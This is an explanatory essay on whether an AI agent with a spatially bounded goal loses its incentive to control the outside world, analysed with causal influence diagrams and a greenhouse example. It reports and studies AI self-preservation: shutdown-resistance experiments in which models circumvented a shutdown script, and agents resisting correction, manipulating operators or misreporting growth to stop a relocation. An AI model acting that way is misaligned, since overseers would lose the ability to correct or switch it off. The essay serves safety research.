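# Causally local goals: can an AI whose objective is confined to one region be kept from wanting to control the rest of the world?

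## Goals limited in space and goals limited in time

One way to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer is to limit its goal in time, so that nothing after a certain date counts towards it, or in space, so that nothing outside a certain region counts. A causally local goal is limited in space, so that success depends only on what happens inside a bounded environment, such as a room or a single machine. An AI system with such a goal seems to have no reason to take control of anything outside that environment, including the people who might want to correct the system or switch it off. The exact meaning of "depends" and how well real boundaries hold determine whether this is right.

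### Agents and utility functions

The argument concerns AI systems that act as agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines an artificial agent roughly as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Writers on AI safety also call such a system goal-directed. A language model that only answers questions is hardly an agent in this sense, but it becomes part of one when other software takes an objective from a user, prompts the model for a plan, carries out the plan and revises it as results come in.

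The usual way to write down an agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers help when goals conflict. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a machine that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide, before it acts, how much weight to give each game. The numbers also help when the agent is unsure what an action will bring about. It can weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total, which economists call expected utility. Saying that such an agent has a reason or an incentive to do something means only that doing it would raise expected utility, and doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

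An agent values its final goals for their own sake and pursues instrumental goals because they help it achieve its final goals, as when someone saves money to buy a house. The essay *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes between the objective that designers select a system to do well at and the goal that the system itself pursues. Evolution gave insects the instincts that keep a complex colony running, but no insect needs to understand the colony or aim at its success. An AI system could likewise do well at a bounded task without having a bounded goal. The case for local goals assumes an agent that really does pursue the bounded objective.

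### Why almost any goal can lead an agent to resist correction

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains the core of the worry with a machine whose goal is to play good chess. The machine should try to stay on, because it can't play chess when it is off. The goal doesn't mention off switches, but almost every plan for achieving it requires the machine to be running. An action that makes shutdown less likely and barely interferes with play raises the expected amount of good chess, so an agent that maximises expected utility will take it. The best-known version of the argument is computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that fetches coffee. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes Russell's conclusion that the same holds for "more or less any definite objective".

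The same reasoning applies to changing an agent's goal. An agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it, so almost any goal gives the agent an incentive to keep that goal from being replaced. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats shutdown and goal change as equivalent, because shutting an agent down amounts to giving it the new goal of shutting down immediately, and changing its goal amounts to shutting it down and putting a different agent in its place. An agent can also have reason to acquire energy, matter, money and computing power whatever its final goal is, because these resources are useful for so many purposes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence, since very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, though *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this leaves open how much power an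 agent would pursue.

Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set for such an agent in 2015. It should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. If the argument above is right, an ordinary goal gives an agent some reason to violate each of these requirements.

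Experiments on language models support the argument to a degree. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems and told them, partway through, that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to keep answering between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained that complying meant requesting the next problem as usual. The resistance therefore looks at least as much like confusion about conflicting instructions as like self-preservation.

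Such tests also leave some relevant behavior unmeasured. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a more recent evaluation, checks whether agents comply with a shutdown request once it arrives, but not whether they would act earlier to keep anyone from making one. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. The theoretical argument predicts that a capable planner would act early, so judging what an agent has reason to control still depends mostly on theory.

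### Two ways to limit a goal

Conitzer notes that the words "more or less" in Russell's sentence leave room for exceptions, and his own candidate is an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down. AIs with limited goals may be another exception, and the coffee machine may be an example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival is useful to that machine only until it has fetched the coffee.

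A designer can limit a goal in time by giving it a horizon, the last moment at which events can count towards the agent's utility. An agent with a one-hour horizon gains nothing from influence it could use only next year, so it has no reason to slowly accumulate money, allies or hardware. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) supports the idea with a model in which an agent faces some chance of shutdown and can, at a cost, remove human control in advance. For any fixed chance of shutdown and any finite cost, the agent has an incentive to do so only if the weight it gives to later rewards exceeds a threshold. The model discounts later rewards gradually, whereas a horizon cuts them off, but in both cases an agent that gives the future little weight has less to gain from a fight over its own future. A designer would still need to know where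 the threshold lies.

A goal can also be limited by region. A thermostat for one building has no target temperature for the building across the street, and a far more capable system could have a utility function just as narrow. Bostrom proposed something close to this in 2014 under the name "domesticity". According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a blog commentary on the book, he reasoned that nobody knows how to specify what a very powerful AI should do in the world at large, but someone might manage to specify what it should do in one particular situation. Domesticity goes further than a regional goal because it requires an agent that is motivated to *act* on a small scale. A regional goal limits what counts as success but leaves the agent free to act anywhere, in the expectation that it will find no reason to act outside its region.

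Writers on AI risk often treat the two limits together. *AGI safety from first principles* lists "scale" among six traits of a goal-directed agent, meaning that the agent's choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long time horizons. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* illustrates both with the human desire for approval. People evolved to seek approval from those around them, and some now seek it from the whole world, which extends the goal in space, or from later generations, which extends it in time. The same paper says that a goal such as "follow instructions" may be simpler for a neural network to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", so a limit that held in training could disappear later. This could make a limited goal hard to train, but whether the limit would make a system safer is a separate question. That question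 comes first, because a limit that doesn't improve safety is not worth training for.

Both limits rest on the hope that an agent with no stake in something has no reason to control it. If an agent's utility doesn't depend on anything that happens after a time horizon, power over later events is worth nothing to the agent. The same reasoning seems to apply to power over events outside a region if the agent's utility depends only on what happens inside it.

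As a general rule, though, this hope is false. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe of separate regions and an agent that can act in each of them. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility is the same whatever state that region is in. It can still collect resources there and use them in another region. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, and collecting them yields more than it uses up, then every optimal strategy takes resources from that region. In a toy version where the regions consist of bits and the agent can burn bits for energy, it burns nearly every bit in the region it is indifferent to and uses the energy to set bits elsewhere to the values it prefers.

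The theorem is about ideal maximisers, and the model assumes that resources can pass freely between regions. It therefore does not rule out the narrower hope that an agent will not seek to control the outside if it cares about nothing there *and* nothing there can help or hurt what it does care about. How much safety a regional goal brings then depends on how often that second condition holds.

### The greenhouse

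Suppose an AI agent tends a crop in a sealed greenhouse. It sets the lamps, water and fertiliser, and its utility is the number of kilograms of crop inside the greenhouse on day 30. This goal is limited in both space and time, so a good harvest in the greenhouse next door doesn't change the agent's utility, and neither does the whole crop rotting on day 31.

The agent maximises kilograms of crop in one greenhouse. Its utility function does not include the electricity grid outside, the technician who might correct the agent or switch it off, the soil laboratory some distance away that holds a record of the greenhouse soil, or the computers that anyone can rent. The agent therefore has no preference about who else gets electricity, whether the technician is content, what the laboratory keeps in its files or who rents the computers.

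Yet each of them could matter to the crop. If the lamps draw their power from the grid, a failure on day 12 leaves the plants in the dark. A technician who shuts the agent down on day 20 may leave them without water, but one who plans to replace it on day 40 is no threat to the harvest, so the limit in time removes a reason to interfere that the limit in space leaves in place. The laboratory's record might show that the soil is short of nitrogen, which would change the agent's choice of fertiliser dose. On rented computers it could simulate thousands of lighting schedules and pick the best. Only some of the four give the agent a reason to exert control, since an agent that would gain from reading the record, for example, need not gain anything from altering it. Causal diagrams can make this notion of control exact.

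Does a goal that mentions only the greenhouse remove the agent's reasons to control the grid, the technician, the laboratory and the computers? If the goal alone is not enough, what would have to be true of the greenhouse, or what would a designer have to add?

The answers bear on a long-running dispute over whether accepting correction is "anti-natural", meaning that it conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did much of the early work on corrigibility, hold that corrigibility is very hard to achieve, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* traces their unusual confidence to technical intuitions they formed while trying. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that the most useful definition keeps only one requirement, that the agent does not try to prevent its own shutdown, and that this core is not anti-natural.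 The dispute depends largely on what the agent's preferences are about. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* separates preferences over future states of the world from other kinds, and *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies to the pessimists that nobody needs to build AI systems with long-term goals of the first kind and then optimise them extremely hard. The greenhouse agent is a useful test because its goal is entirely about a future state of the world, but one that is small and near. If such a goal gives the agent no reason to interfere with the technician, then goal-directed reasoning and tolerance of correction are compatible, at least for modest tasks, and the pessimists' argument applies mainly to ambitious goals. If the agent still has reason to interfere, the argument applies even to small, local goals. Even an agent that doesn't interfere would meet only part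 of what Soares and colleagues asked for, since an agent with no stake in its off switch has no reason to repair it when it breaks.

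## How a causal diagram shows what an agent has reason to control

Whether the greenhouse agent has reason to control the electricity grid depends on its goal and on what causes what in its environment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) showed how to work this out from a causal diagram called an influence diagram. Decision analysts had long used these diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues used them to predict how a system would behave if it pursued a given objective as well as possible in a given environment.

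### Causal models and influence diagrams

A structural causal model has a set of variables and, for each one, a rule that fixes its value given the values of its direct causes. All the randomness comes from background variables, which have their own probabilities and are independent of one another. Once the background variables are set, the rules determine everything else. No variable may cause itself, even indirectly.

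In a simple model of the greenhouse, the worst weather of the month has a severity from 1 to 100, with each number equally likely. The agent chooses whether to call the grid operator and persuade them to keep a spare line ready. The power stays on if the severity is 90 or less without the call, or 99 or less with it. The crop weighs 100 kg on day 30 if the power stays on and 20 kg if it fails. The street lights outside run on the same power and go out when it fails.

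An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other rule alone. If someone intervenes to keep the power on, the crop reaches 100 kg in any weather, and the weather itself is unaffected. Observing that the power is on, by contrast, is evidence that the weather was not at its worst. A "soft" intervention replaces the rule with another rule instead of a fixed value.

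A causal influence diagram represents the model with three kinds of node. The agent chooses the value of a decision node, a utility node is a quantity the agent tries to make large, and chance nodes represent everything else. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second, except that an arrow into a decision means the agent knows the first variable when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. In the greenhouse diagram, the call is the decision and the crop is the utility. Arrows run from the call and the weather to the power, and from the power to the crop and the street lights. No arrow enters the call, because the agent decides before it knows the weather.

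The diagram does not specify the rule the agent uses to make decisions. A policy supplies that rule by assigning a decision to everything the agent might observe. The result is an ordinary causal model, which can be used to calculate expected utility. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

Power has no value of its own in this diagram and matters only for its effect on the crop. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) uses the same distinction in a procedure for constructing influence diagrams automatically. The procedure gives a value node only to variables that contribute some value of their own, though the others may still matter through what they cause.

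The arrows have to follow the real causes, and data alone may not be enough to identify them. Suppose the power always matched what the agent asked for. In one diagram, the request affects the crop through the power. In another, separate arrows run from the request to the power and from the request to the crop. Both diagrams would predict the same results for every policy, but only the first shows that the agent has reason to control the power. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show that statistical agreement is not enough.

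### Which observations an agent can ignore

Two variables can be statistically related even when neither causes the other, and the relation can disappear once a third variable is known. A test called d-separation finds such cases from the diagram alone. It checks whether the known variables block every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

The greenhouse diagram has an example of each pattern used in the test. In the chain from weather to power to crop, knowing whether the power held blocks the path, so a weather report adds nothing to a forecast of the crop. The power is also a common cause of the street lights and the crop, and knowing whether it held blocks that path too. Where two arrows meet, as those from the call and the weather do at the power, the path is instead blocked until someone knows the variable where they meet or something that variable causes,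 such as the state of the street lights. For example, the severity of the weather alone doesn't show whether the agent made the call, but if the severity was 95 and the power held, the agent must have called.

If the known variables block every path between two other variables, those two are d-separated. They are then independent given the known variables, whatever the rules and probabilities in the model.

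This test identifies observations that an agent can safely ignore. Suppose the agent reads a thermometer in the greenhouse and also a screen that copies the thermometer. Given the thermometer reading and the agent's decision, the screen carries no further information about the crop. In general, an observation is useless if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node that the decision can affect. Deleting the arrows from all useless observations to the decision gives the *minimal reduction* of the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that some optimal policy uses only the observations that remain. (The same test, with an imaginary arrow added, shows which unobserved variables might be worth observing.)

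### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing that variable's rule as well as its own policy. In the greenhouse model, the agent's best policy is to call the operator, which gives an expected crop of 99.2 kg. If it could also choose the weather, it would choose a calm month and harvest 100 kg for certain. The value of controlling the weather is therefore 0.8 kg.

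A variable in a causal diagram can have positive value of control exactly when the diagram's minimal reduction contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from that variable to a utility node. The path may pass through the decision. If the thermometer is broken, an agent that could make it accurate might water the plants better, so the thermometer can have value of control. The screen can't have value of control if the reduction deleted an arrow on its only route to the crop.

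But a greenhouse controller cannot change the weather. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Value of control measures what an agent would do with powers it may not have, so predicting what it will do with its actual decision also requires knowing what that decision can change.

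### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues combine the two conditions in a single quantity. Let X(d) be the value X would have if the agent made decision d. Let U(x) be the utility if an intervention set X to x while everything else, including the agent's actual decision, followed its usual rules. Substituting X(d) for x gives the nested counterfactual U(X(d)), which is the utility if X behaved as though the agent had chosen d while the rest of the world responded to the agent's actual decision. It captures only the effect that the alternative decision has on utility through X.

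An agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in a given situation if, for every optimal policy, some decision d makes the expected value of U(X(d)) differ from the expected value of U. This means that if the agent could choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else, that choice would affect the expected value of U.

In the greenhouse, the expected crop without the call is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 kg. With the call it is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 = 99.2 kg, so the only optimal policy is to call. If the agent calls but the power behaves as if it hadn't, the power fails at severities 91 to 99, where the call would have kept it on. This reduces the crop by 80 kg in each of those nine cases in a hundred, and the expected crop falls back to 92 kg. Because the two expectations differ, the agent has a control incentive on the power, and the size of that incentive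 is the difference, 7.2 kg.

The call affects the crop only through the power, so comparing a call with no call gives the same number as the nested counterfactual. The two differ if the call has another effect. Suppose the agent has to interrupt the watering while it negotiates, which reduces the crop by 1 kg whatever happens to the grid. Calling now yields 98.2 kg, only 6.2 kg more than not calling. The nested counterfactual compares that 98.2 kg with the 91 kg the agent would get if it called but the power behaved as if it hadn't. The difference is still 7.2 kg, which is the effect through the power alone.

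In the original model, without that interruption, full control of the power would be worth only 0.8 kg, the same as control of the weather. Value of control is how much the agent could add to the 99.2 kg it can already expect, whereas the 7.2 kg is how much it would lose if its call stopped affecting the power.

### The path criterion

We can often rule out a control incentive without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. We don't need to form the minimal reduction first, because it deletes only arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it.

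To prove that a missing path rules out an incentive, take any model that fits the diagram and any policy, and suppose no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either no path runs from the decision to X or no path runs from X to a utility node.

- If no path runs from the decision to X, the decision can't affect X. X(d) is the same as X for every d, so substituting one for the other changes nothing.
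- If no path runs from X to a utility node, no change in X can affect the utility, and that includes a change to X(d).

In both cases U(X(d)) equals U for every setting of the background variables. The expected values are therefore equal, and there is no incentive.

The proof uses no probabilities and doesn't assume that the policy is good. If the diagram is right, an agent has nothing to gain through X, however capable it is. This makes the result attractive for safety, because most arguments about what an AI system won't do become weaker as the system becomes more capable.

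For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which the incentive exists. They start with a path from the decision through X to a utility node. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the only optimal choice is 1. If X behaves as if the agent had chosen 0, the rest of the path copies that 0 and the utility drops from 1 to 0. So whenever such a path exists, at least one model with that diagram has a control incentive on X, and no test that uses only the diagram could rule the incentive out.

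Applied to the greenhouse, the two criteria give these results:

| Variable | Path from the call? | Path to the crop? | Value of control possible? | Control incentive possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Street lights | Yes | No | No | No |

### How much a diagram can establish

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, whereas a missing path rules one out. The greenhouse diagram would look the same if the call raised the chance of power from 0.9 to 0.900001, an expected gain of 80 milligrams of crop. Carey (2024) adds in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the diagram permits one.

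The definition also leaves out side effects. The agent's call keeps the street lights on in nine more cases out of a hundred, but the agent has no control incentive on the lights because they don't affect the crop. This distinction may matter little to residents, since the lights go on and off with the power, which the agent has good reason to control. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

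The answer can also depend on which part of a system one calls the agent. Carey discusses a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its utility, it can have a control incentive on the future state of its environment. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, its effect on the future state counts as a side effect. The machine is physically the same either way, and any harm it does is just as finely tuned to reward. A missing path in a diagram is therefore not reassuring if it results only from a convenient choice of what to call the agent.

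Drawing a causal diagram also requires knowing the causal relationships. Everitt and colleagues think this is often manageable, because many of the relevant ones follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. They acknowledge that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. If the agent could lay a cable to a neighbour's generator next week, a diagram without the generator would omit a path that the agent might create.

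### Control incentives and intentions

A control incentive is close to what people ordinarily mean by a reason for acting, but the two aren't always the same. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention with a similar thought experiment. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that outcome been guaranteed under the other action too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew it would happen.

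Ward and colleagues' definition counts instrumental goals as intended too, so the coffee-fetching robot in another of their examples intends to resist being switched off. The definition also ties intentions to particular circumstances, which means the greenhouse agent intentionally keeps the power on only at severities 91 to 99. At lower severities the power would have held without the call.

The path criterion for intention is provably identical to the one for control incentives, so a diagram that rules out one also rules out the other. An agent can intend to affect a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. For any diagram with such a path, there is some model in which the agent does intend to affect that variable.

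When the path exists, though, an agent can have a control incentive on a variable without intending to control it. Suppose that negotiating with the grid operator now reduces the crop by 10 kg, because the plants go without water for longer. Calling yields 89.2 kg and not calling yields 92 kg, so the best policy is not to call. By the definition of Everitt and colleagues, the agent still has a control incentive on the power, because it would expect 99.2 kg if the call could affect the grid without affecting the watering. But it forms no intention about the power, since it refrains from calling only to protect the watering. The incentive indicates that the agent might try to influence the power if doing so reduced the crop by less.

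Carey defines two versions of intention, which clarifies how intention relates to control incentives. Under the first, an agent intends its effect on a variable if a worse policy would do as well as the agent's once given the same effect. Under the second, the agent intends the effect if, without it, the agent's own policy would do no better than the worse one. The second is closer to a control incentive, which requires only that utility change at all. With the 10 kg cost, the agent's choice to leave the power alone meets neither definition.

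Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues normally apply their definition to the agent's own model of the world, whereas control incentives are normally analyzed with a diagram of the actual environment. An agent that mistakenly believed the street lights warmed its plants could intend to keep them on, even though no real path runs from the lights to the crop. Without that path, the agent would gain nothing by interfering with the lights, but it might still do so.

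An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which is to guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was evidently not a sufficient reason for going there. Agents that had trained with coins in many different places did change course. For the greenhouse, the equivalent test would be to install a reliable backup generator and see whether the calls to the operator stop.

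### More than one decision

The path criterion covers a single decision, but the greenhouse agent acts every day for a month. One solution is to treat the agent's choice of a policy for the whole month as the single decision. That shows whether the agent can gain from influencing the grid at some point, but not which day's decision gives it the opportunity.

Carey instead takes one decision at a time and fixes the policy for all the others. Whether an incentive exists can then depend on the agent's other decisions. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only if both show 9. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has a control incentive on the position of the second, but if it sets the first to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does next, so it has no such incentive. One therefore has to specify whether an incentive should exist for all optimal policies, for at least one of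 them, or for suboptimal policies too.

One decision relies on another if changing the policy at the second can make a previously optimal rule at the first no longer optimal, as happens with the two dials. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) adapts an older test from game theory that shows from the diagram alone when this can't happen. Exact criteria for incentives across several decisions have been harder to find. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) gives one for the value of observing a variable, in diagrams where the agent forgets nothing that is still useful, and leaves control incentives to future work.

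Ruling incentives out is easier. Carey proves that one can treat every other decision as a chance variable and apply the ordinary path criterion. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, the agent has no control incentive on X at that decision, whatever policies it follows at the others. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that optimises each action only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper applies the single-decision criterion to one action after another in much the same way. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which learns to maximise its total reward, can have a control incentive on every later state, whereas a MONA agent can have one only on the state that directly follows its action and on the rewards for that step.

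Treating later decisions as chance variables adds paths, because arrows into those decisions also count. Suppose the agent's decision on day 3 can affect what a greenhouse sensor shows on day 7, when the agent will use the reading to decide how much to water. A path then runs from the day 3 decision through the sensor reading and the day 7 decision to the crop. The agent can have a reason to control the reading even if the sensor doesn't directly affect the plants, because the reading affects how much the agent will water.

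## What it takes for a goal to be causally local

The greenhouse agent's utility depends only on the crop, but its diagram still allows a control incentive on the power supply. So a goal can be local in one sense without being local in the sense that matters for safety. We can separate these senses by dividing a diagram's variables into inside variables, which describe the bounded region the goal concerns, and outside variables, which are all the others. The agent's decision counts as inside.

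### Three conditions

A goal is *scope-local* if its utility function takes only inside variables as arguments. In the diagram, this means that every arrow into a utility node starts at an inside variable.

*Control closure* holds if no directed path runs from the agent's decision through an outside variable to the utility.

*Full closure* holds if no directed path leads from any outside variable to the utility, whether or not the agent's decision comes before that variable.

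A designer can make a goal scope-local just by writing the utility function. Closure also depends on how the world works. Two small graphs show that scope-locality guarantees neither form of it:

- Call → grid power → crop. The utility is the weight of the crop, so the goal is scope-local. But the path from the call passes through the grid, which is outside, so both forms of closure fail.
- Watering → crop ← weather. Here the greenhouse gets its light from the sun. The goal is again scope-local, and control closure holds because the agent can't affect the weather. Full closure fails because the weather is an ancestor of the crop.

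Full closure implies both scope-locality and control closure, because it rules out any outside ancestor of the utility. An outside argument of the utility function would be such an ancestor, and so would an outside variable on a path from the decision to the utility. Control closure doesn't imply scope-locality. If the agent also got ten points for every sunny day, its goal would directly concern the weather, but the agent still couldn't affect the weather.

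Full closure removes all value of control over the outside. The utility follows from the rules of its ancestors, and no outside variable is among them. Replacing an outside variable's rule therefore leaves every policy with the same utility, so the best achievable utility can't improve. Full closure also removes every outside control incentive, because such an incentive requires a path through the outside variable to the utility.

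Control closure removes control incentives on outside variables, but value of control can remain. The agent in the sunlit greenhouse, for example, would still gain from choosing the weather if it could. Because control closure applies the path criterion to each outside variable in turn, whenever it fails, at least one model with the same diagram has a control incentive on something outside.

| Case | Scope-local? | Control closure? | Full closure? | Outside value of control possible? | Outside control incentive possible? |
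| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid power, agent can call the operator | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sunlight, weather beyond the agent's reach | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Same, with points for sunny days | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sealed battery, nothing crosses the walls | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Full closure is slightly stricter than necessary. If a camera shows the agent the traffic outside, a path runs from the traffic to the watering to the crop, so full closure fails. But if the traffic carries no information about the crop, the traffic has no value of control under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, which ignores useless observations.

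Scope-locality on its own constrains an agent very little. Imagine an agent that wants large harvests across the whole country, with a radio in the greenhouse that receives a national harvest report on day 30. Now replace its utility function with the expected national harvest, given everything the agent has observed and done. The new function depends only on radio messages, instrument readings and the agent's own actions, all inside the greenhouse. Yet it gives every policy the same expected utility as the old function, so the agent behaves exactly as before towards every farm in the country. The new goal is not causally local, because the radio report has causes outside the greenhouse that the agent can influence.

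Without the radio, even closure could hold formally. The new function would then score the agent's actions directly, and each score would include the action's expected effect on distant farms. The agent would have no control incentive on the farms but would still do whatever raised their harvests. The closure results are therefore reassuring only if nobody has built outside consequences into the utility function in this way, which can't happen if the function scores only kilograms of crop.

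### The greenhouse under different conditions

Grid power creates another problem besides the phone. When the agent switches lamps on and off, the changing load shifts the grid's voltage very slightly, which affects how brightly the lamps burn. This is a directed path through an outside variable, so control closure fails even if the agent can't make calls. The path is far weaker than the one through the operator, but a diagram doesn't show the difference.

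A sealed battery removes both paths. But for control closure to hold, the agent's own computer must also be inside. If the program runs on a server in another town, every command to the lamps travels through a network outside the greenhouse, and the agent has good reason to care whether that network works. The agent also can't send questions out and use the answers. A question to the soil laboratory affects the reply, the reply affects the fertiliser dose, and the dose affects the crop, so a causal path runs through the laboratory. People outside must also be unable to open the door or switch the agent off, since anyone who could would be another outside cause of the crop.

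Full closure makes sense only for a diagram that begins when the agent starts to act and treats everything earlier as fixed starting conditions. If the diagram includes last week's grid, which charged the battery, then that grid is an ancestor of the crop and full closure fails. The factory that made the battery and the nursery that supplied the seeds would be ancestors too, and full closure would fail in the same way for any object with a history. Control closure doesn't need a restriction on when the diagram begins, because the agent's decisions can't affect the past.

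Next, suppose the agent's utility is the reading on the scale under the plants instead of the weight of the plants. This looks like a more local goal, since it concerns one instrument rather than a whole room. But every path to the crop continues to the reading, so the reading has all the ancestors that the crop has. It has others as well, such as the person who calibrates the scale. Switching from a thing to a measurement of it can therefore never bring closure where there was none, as long as the measurement still responds to the thing. If "inside" shrinks to the scale alone, the crop itself becomes an outside variable, and the agent has a control incentive on it. (Scoring the agent on a fixed model of the crop would be a different matter, because real events might then have no path to the score.)

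The case is harder if someone ships the greenhouse to another country on day 20. If the region is a set of map coordinates, the crop leaves the region with the ship, the utility on day 30 is zero, and the agent has much to gain by stopping the move. If the region is the greenhouse wherever it happens to be, the goal stays scope-local, but the lamps now depend on a foreign grid that the original diagram did not need to include. A diagram that covers the move needs a variable for the location and arrows to the lamps from both countries' grids. Under either definition of the region, the owner who decides on the move is an outside cause. If the agent can affect that decision, for instance by reporting poor growth, control closure fails before the ship arrives.

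### Distance to the goal

In the essay *Locality of goals*, Adam Shimi proposed another definition of a local goal, based on how far from a system one has to look to check whether it has achieved its goal. Given a model of the world, this distance is the radius of the smallest ball around the system that contains enough information to evaluate the goal. The smaller the radius, the more local the goal. "My sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be, "keep the room at 23 °C" is less local, and "no death from cancer in the whole world" is far less local than either.

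The sensor goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of thermostats. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices, so a simple thermostat's goal is about the state of a sensor and hardly about heat. Shimi uses the measure to sort safety problems. A system with a very local goal may "wirehead", which means tampering with its own input to get the reading it is after. A system whose goal lies in the environment may instead seek power as a means, or destroy things its goal leaves out. If the model includes time, the ball also measures how far ahead one has to look. For a robot, twitching as much as possible in the next second is a more local goal than twitching as much as possible for ever.

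A reply to the essay raises several objections, and the most damaging is that the distance depends on what happens. "Keep this room above 23 degrees" is a local goal until someone moves the room across the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a different galaxy. For almost any goal about the environment, the worst-case distance has no upper limit. The measure might then only separate goals about the system's own inputs, outputs and internal state from all other goals.

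The reply also points out that a single radius confuses distance with size. A goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy scores the same as a goal about the entire galaxy. It also isn't clear who has to check that the goal has been met. A person might see that a system has succeeded by reading its memory from 30 cm away, while the system has to consult a second memory 200 miles away. The reply suggests that the system's own distance is the one that matters for safety, because it affects what the system will do.

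A better definition might solve some of these problems. Replacing the ball with several smaller ones, as the reply suggests, would solve the problem with the vase. But no measure of this type can show whether a region is causally closed, because it depends only on where the goal's variables are, not on what influences them. A lamp one metre from the agent can depend on a power station 300 km away. An agent that uses its own sealed reactor to power an underground farm ten kilometres across has a much less local goal by Shimi's measure, but far less reason to control anything beyond its walls.

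The radius has a causal counterpart. A region has control closure exactly if it contains every variable on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility, so the smallest such region consists of just those variables. The smallest region with full closure consists of all the utility's ancestors. Any goal is closed if the boundary is drawn widely enough, so the important question is whether the smallest closed region is small. For the greenhouse on grid power, that region includes the grid and its operator.

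Shimi comes close to this when answering the replies. The intuition behind the essay came from distributed computing, where many machines solve a problem by exchanging messages. Locality there measures how far across the network a machine needs information from to compute its own output. Shimi adds that newer work counts the machines involved instead, and that they needn't form a ball-shaped region of the network.

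### Markov blankets

One of those replies relates locality to Markov blankets, which many writers use to mark the boundary between a system and its surroundings. A set of variables b is a Markov blanket between x and y if x and y are independent once b is known:

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

In a causal diagram, the blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket "screens off" the rest of the diagram, which means that once the blanket is known, the rest provides no further information about the variable.

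We can add a wall socket to the model in which the agent can call the grid operator. The socket is live whenever the grid has power, and the crop depends only on the socket, so the socket is the crop's whole Markov blanket. It screens off the crop from the weather and the grid, which means that anyone who knows whether the socket was live can ignore both when predicting the harvest. But the grid still affects the crop through the socket, and the agent can still affect the grid by calling the operator, so its control incentive on the grid is still 7.2 kg. Screening off is therefore not enough for closure, which requires that nothing outside the boundary affects the utility.

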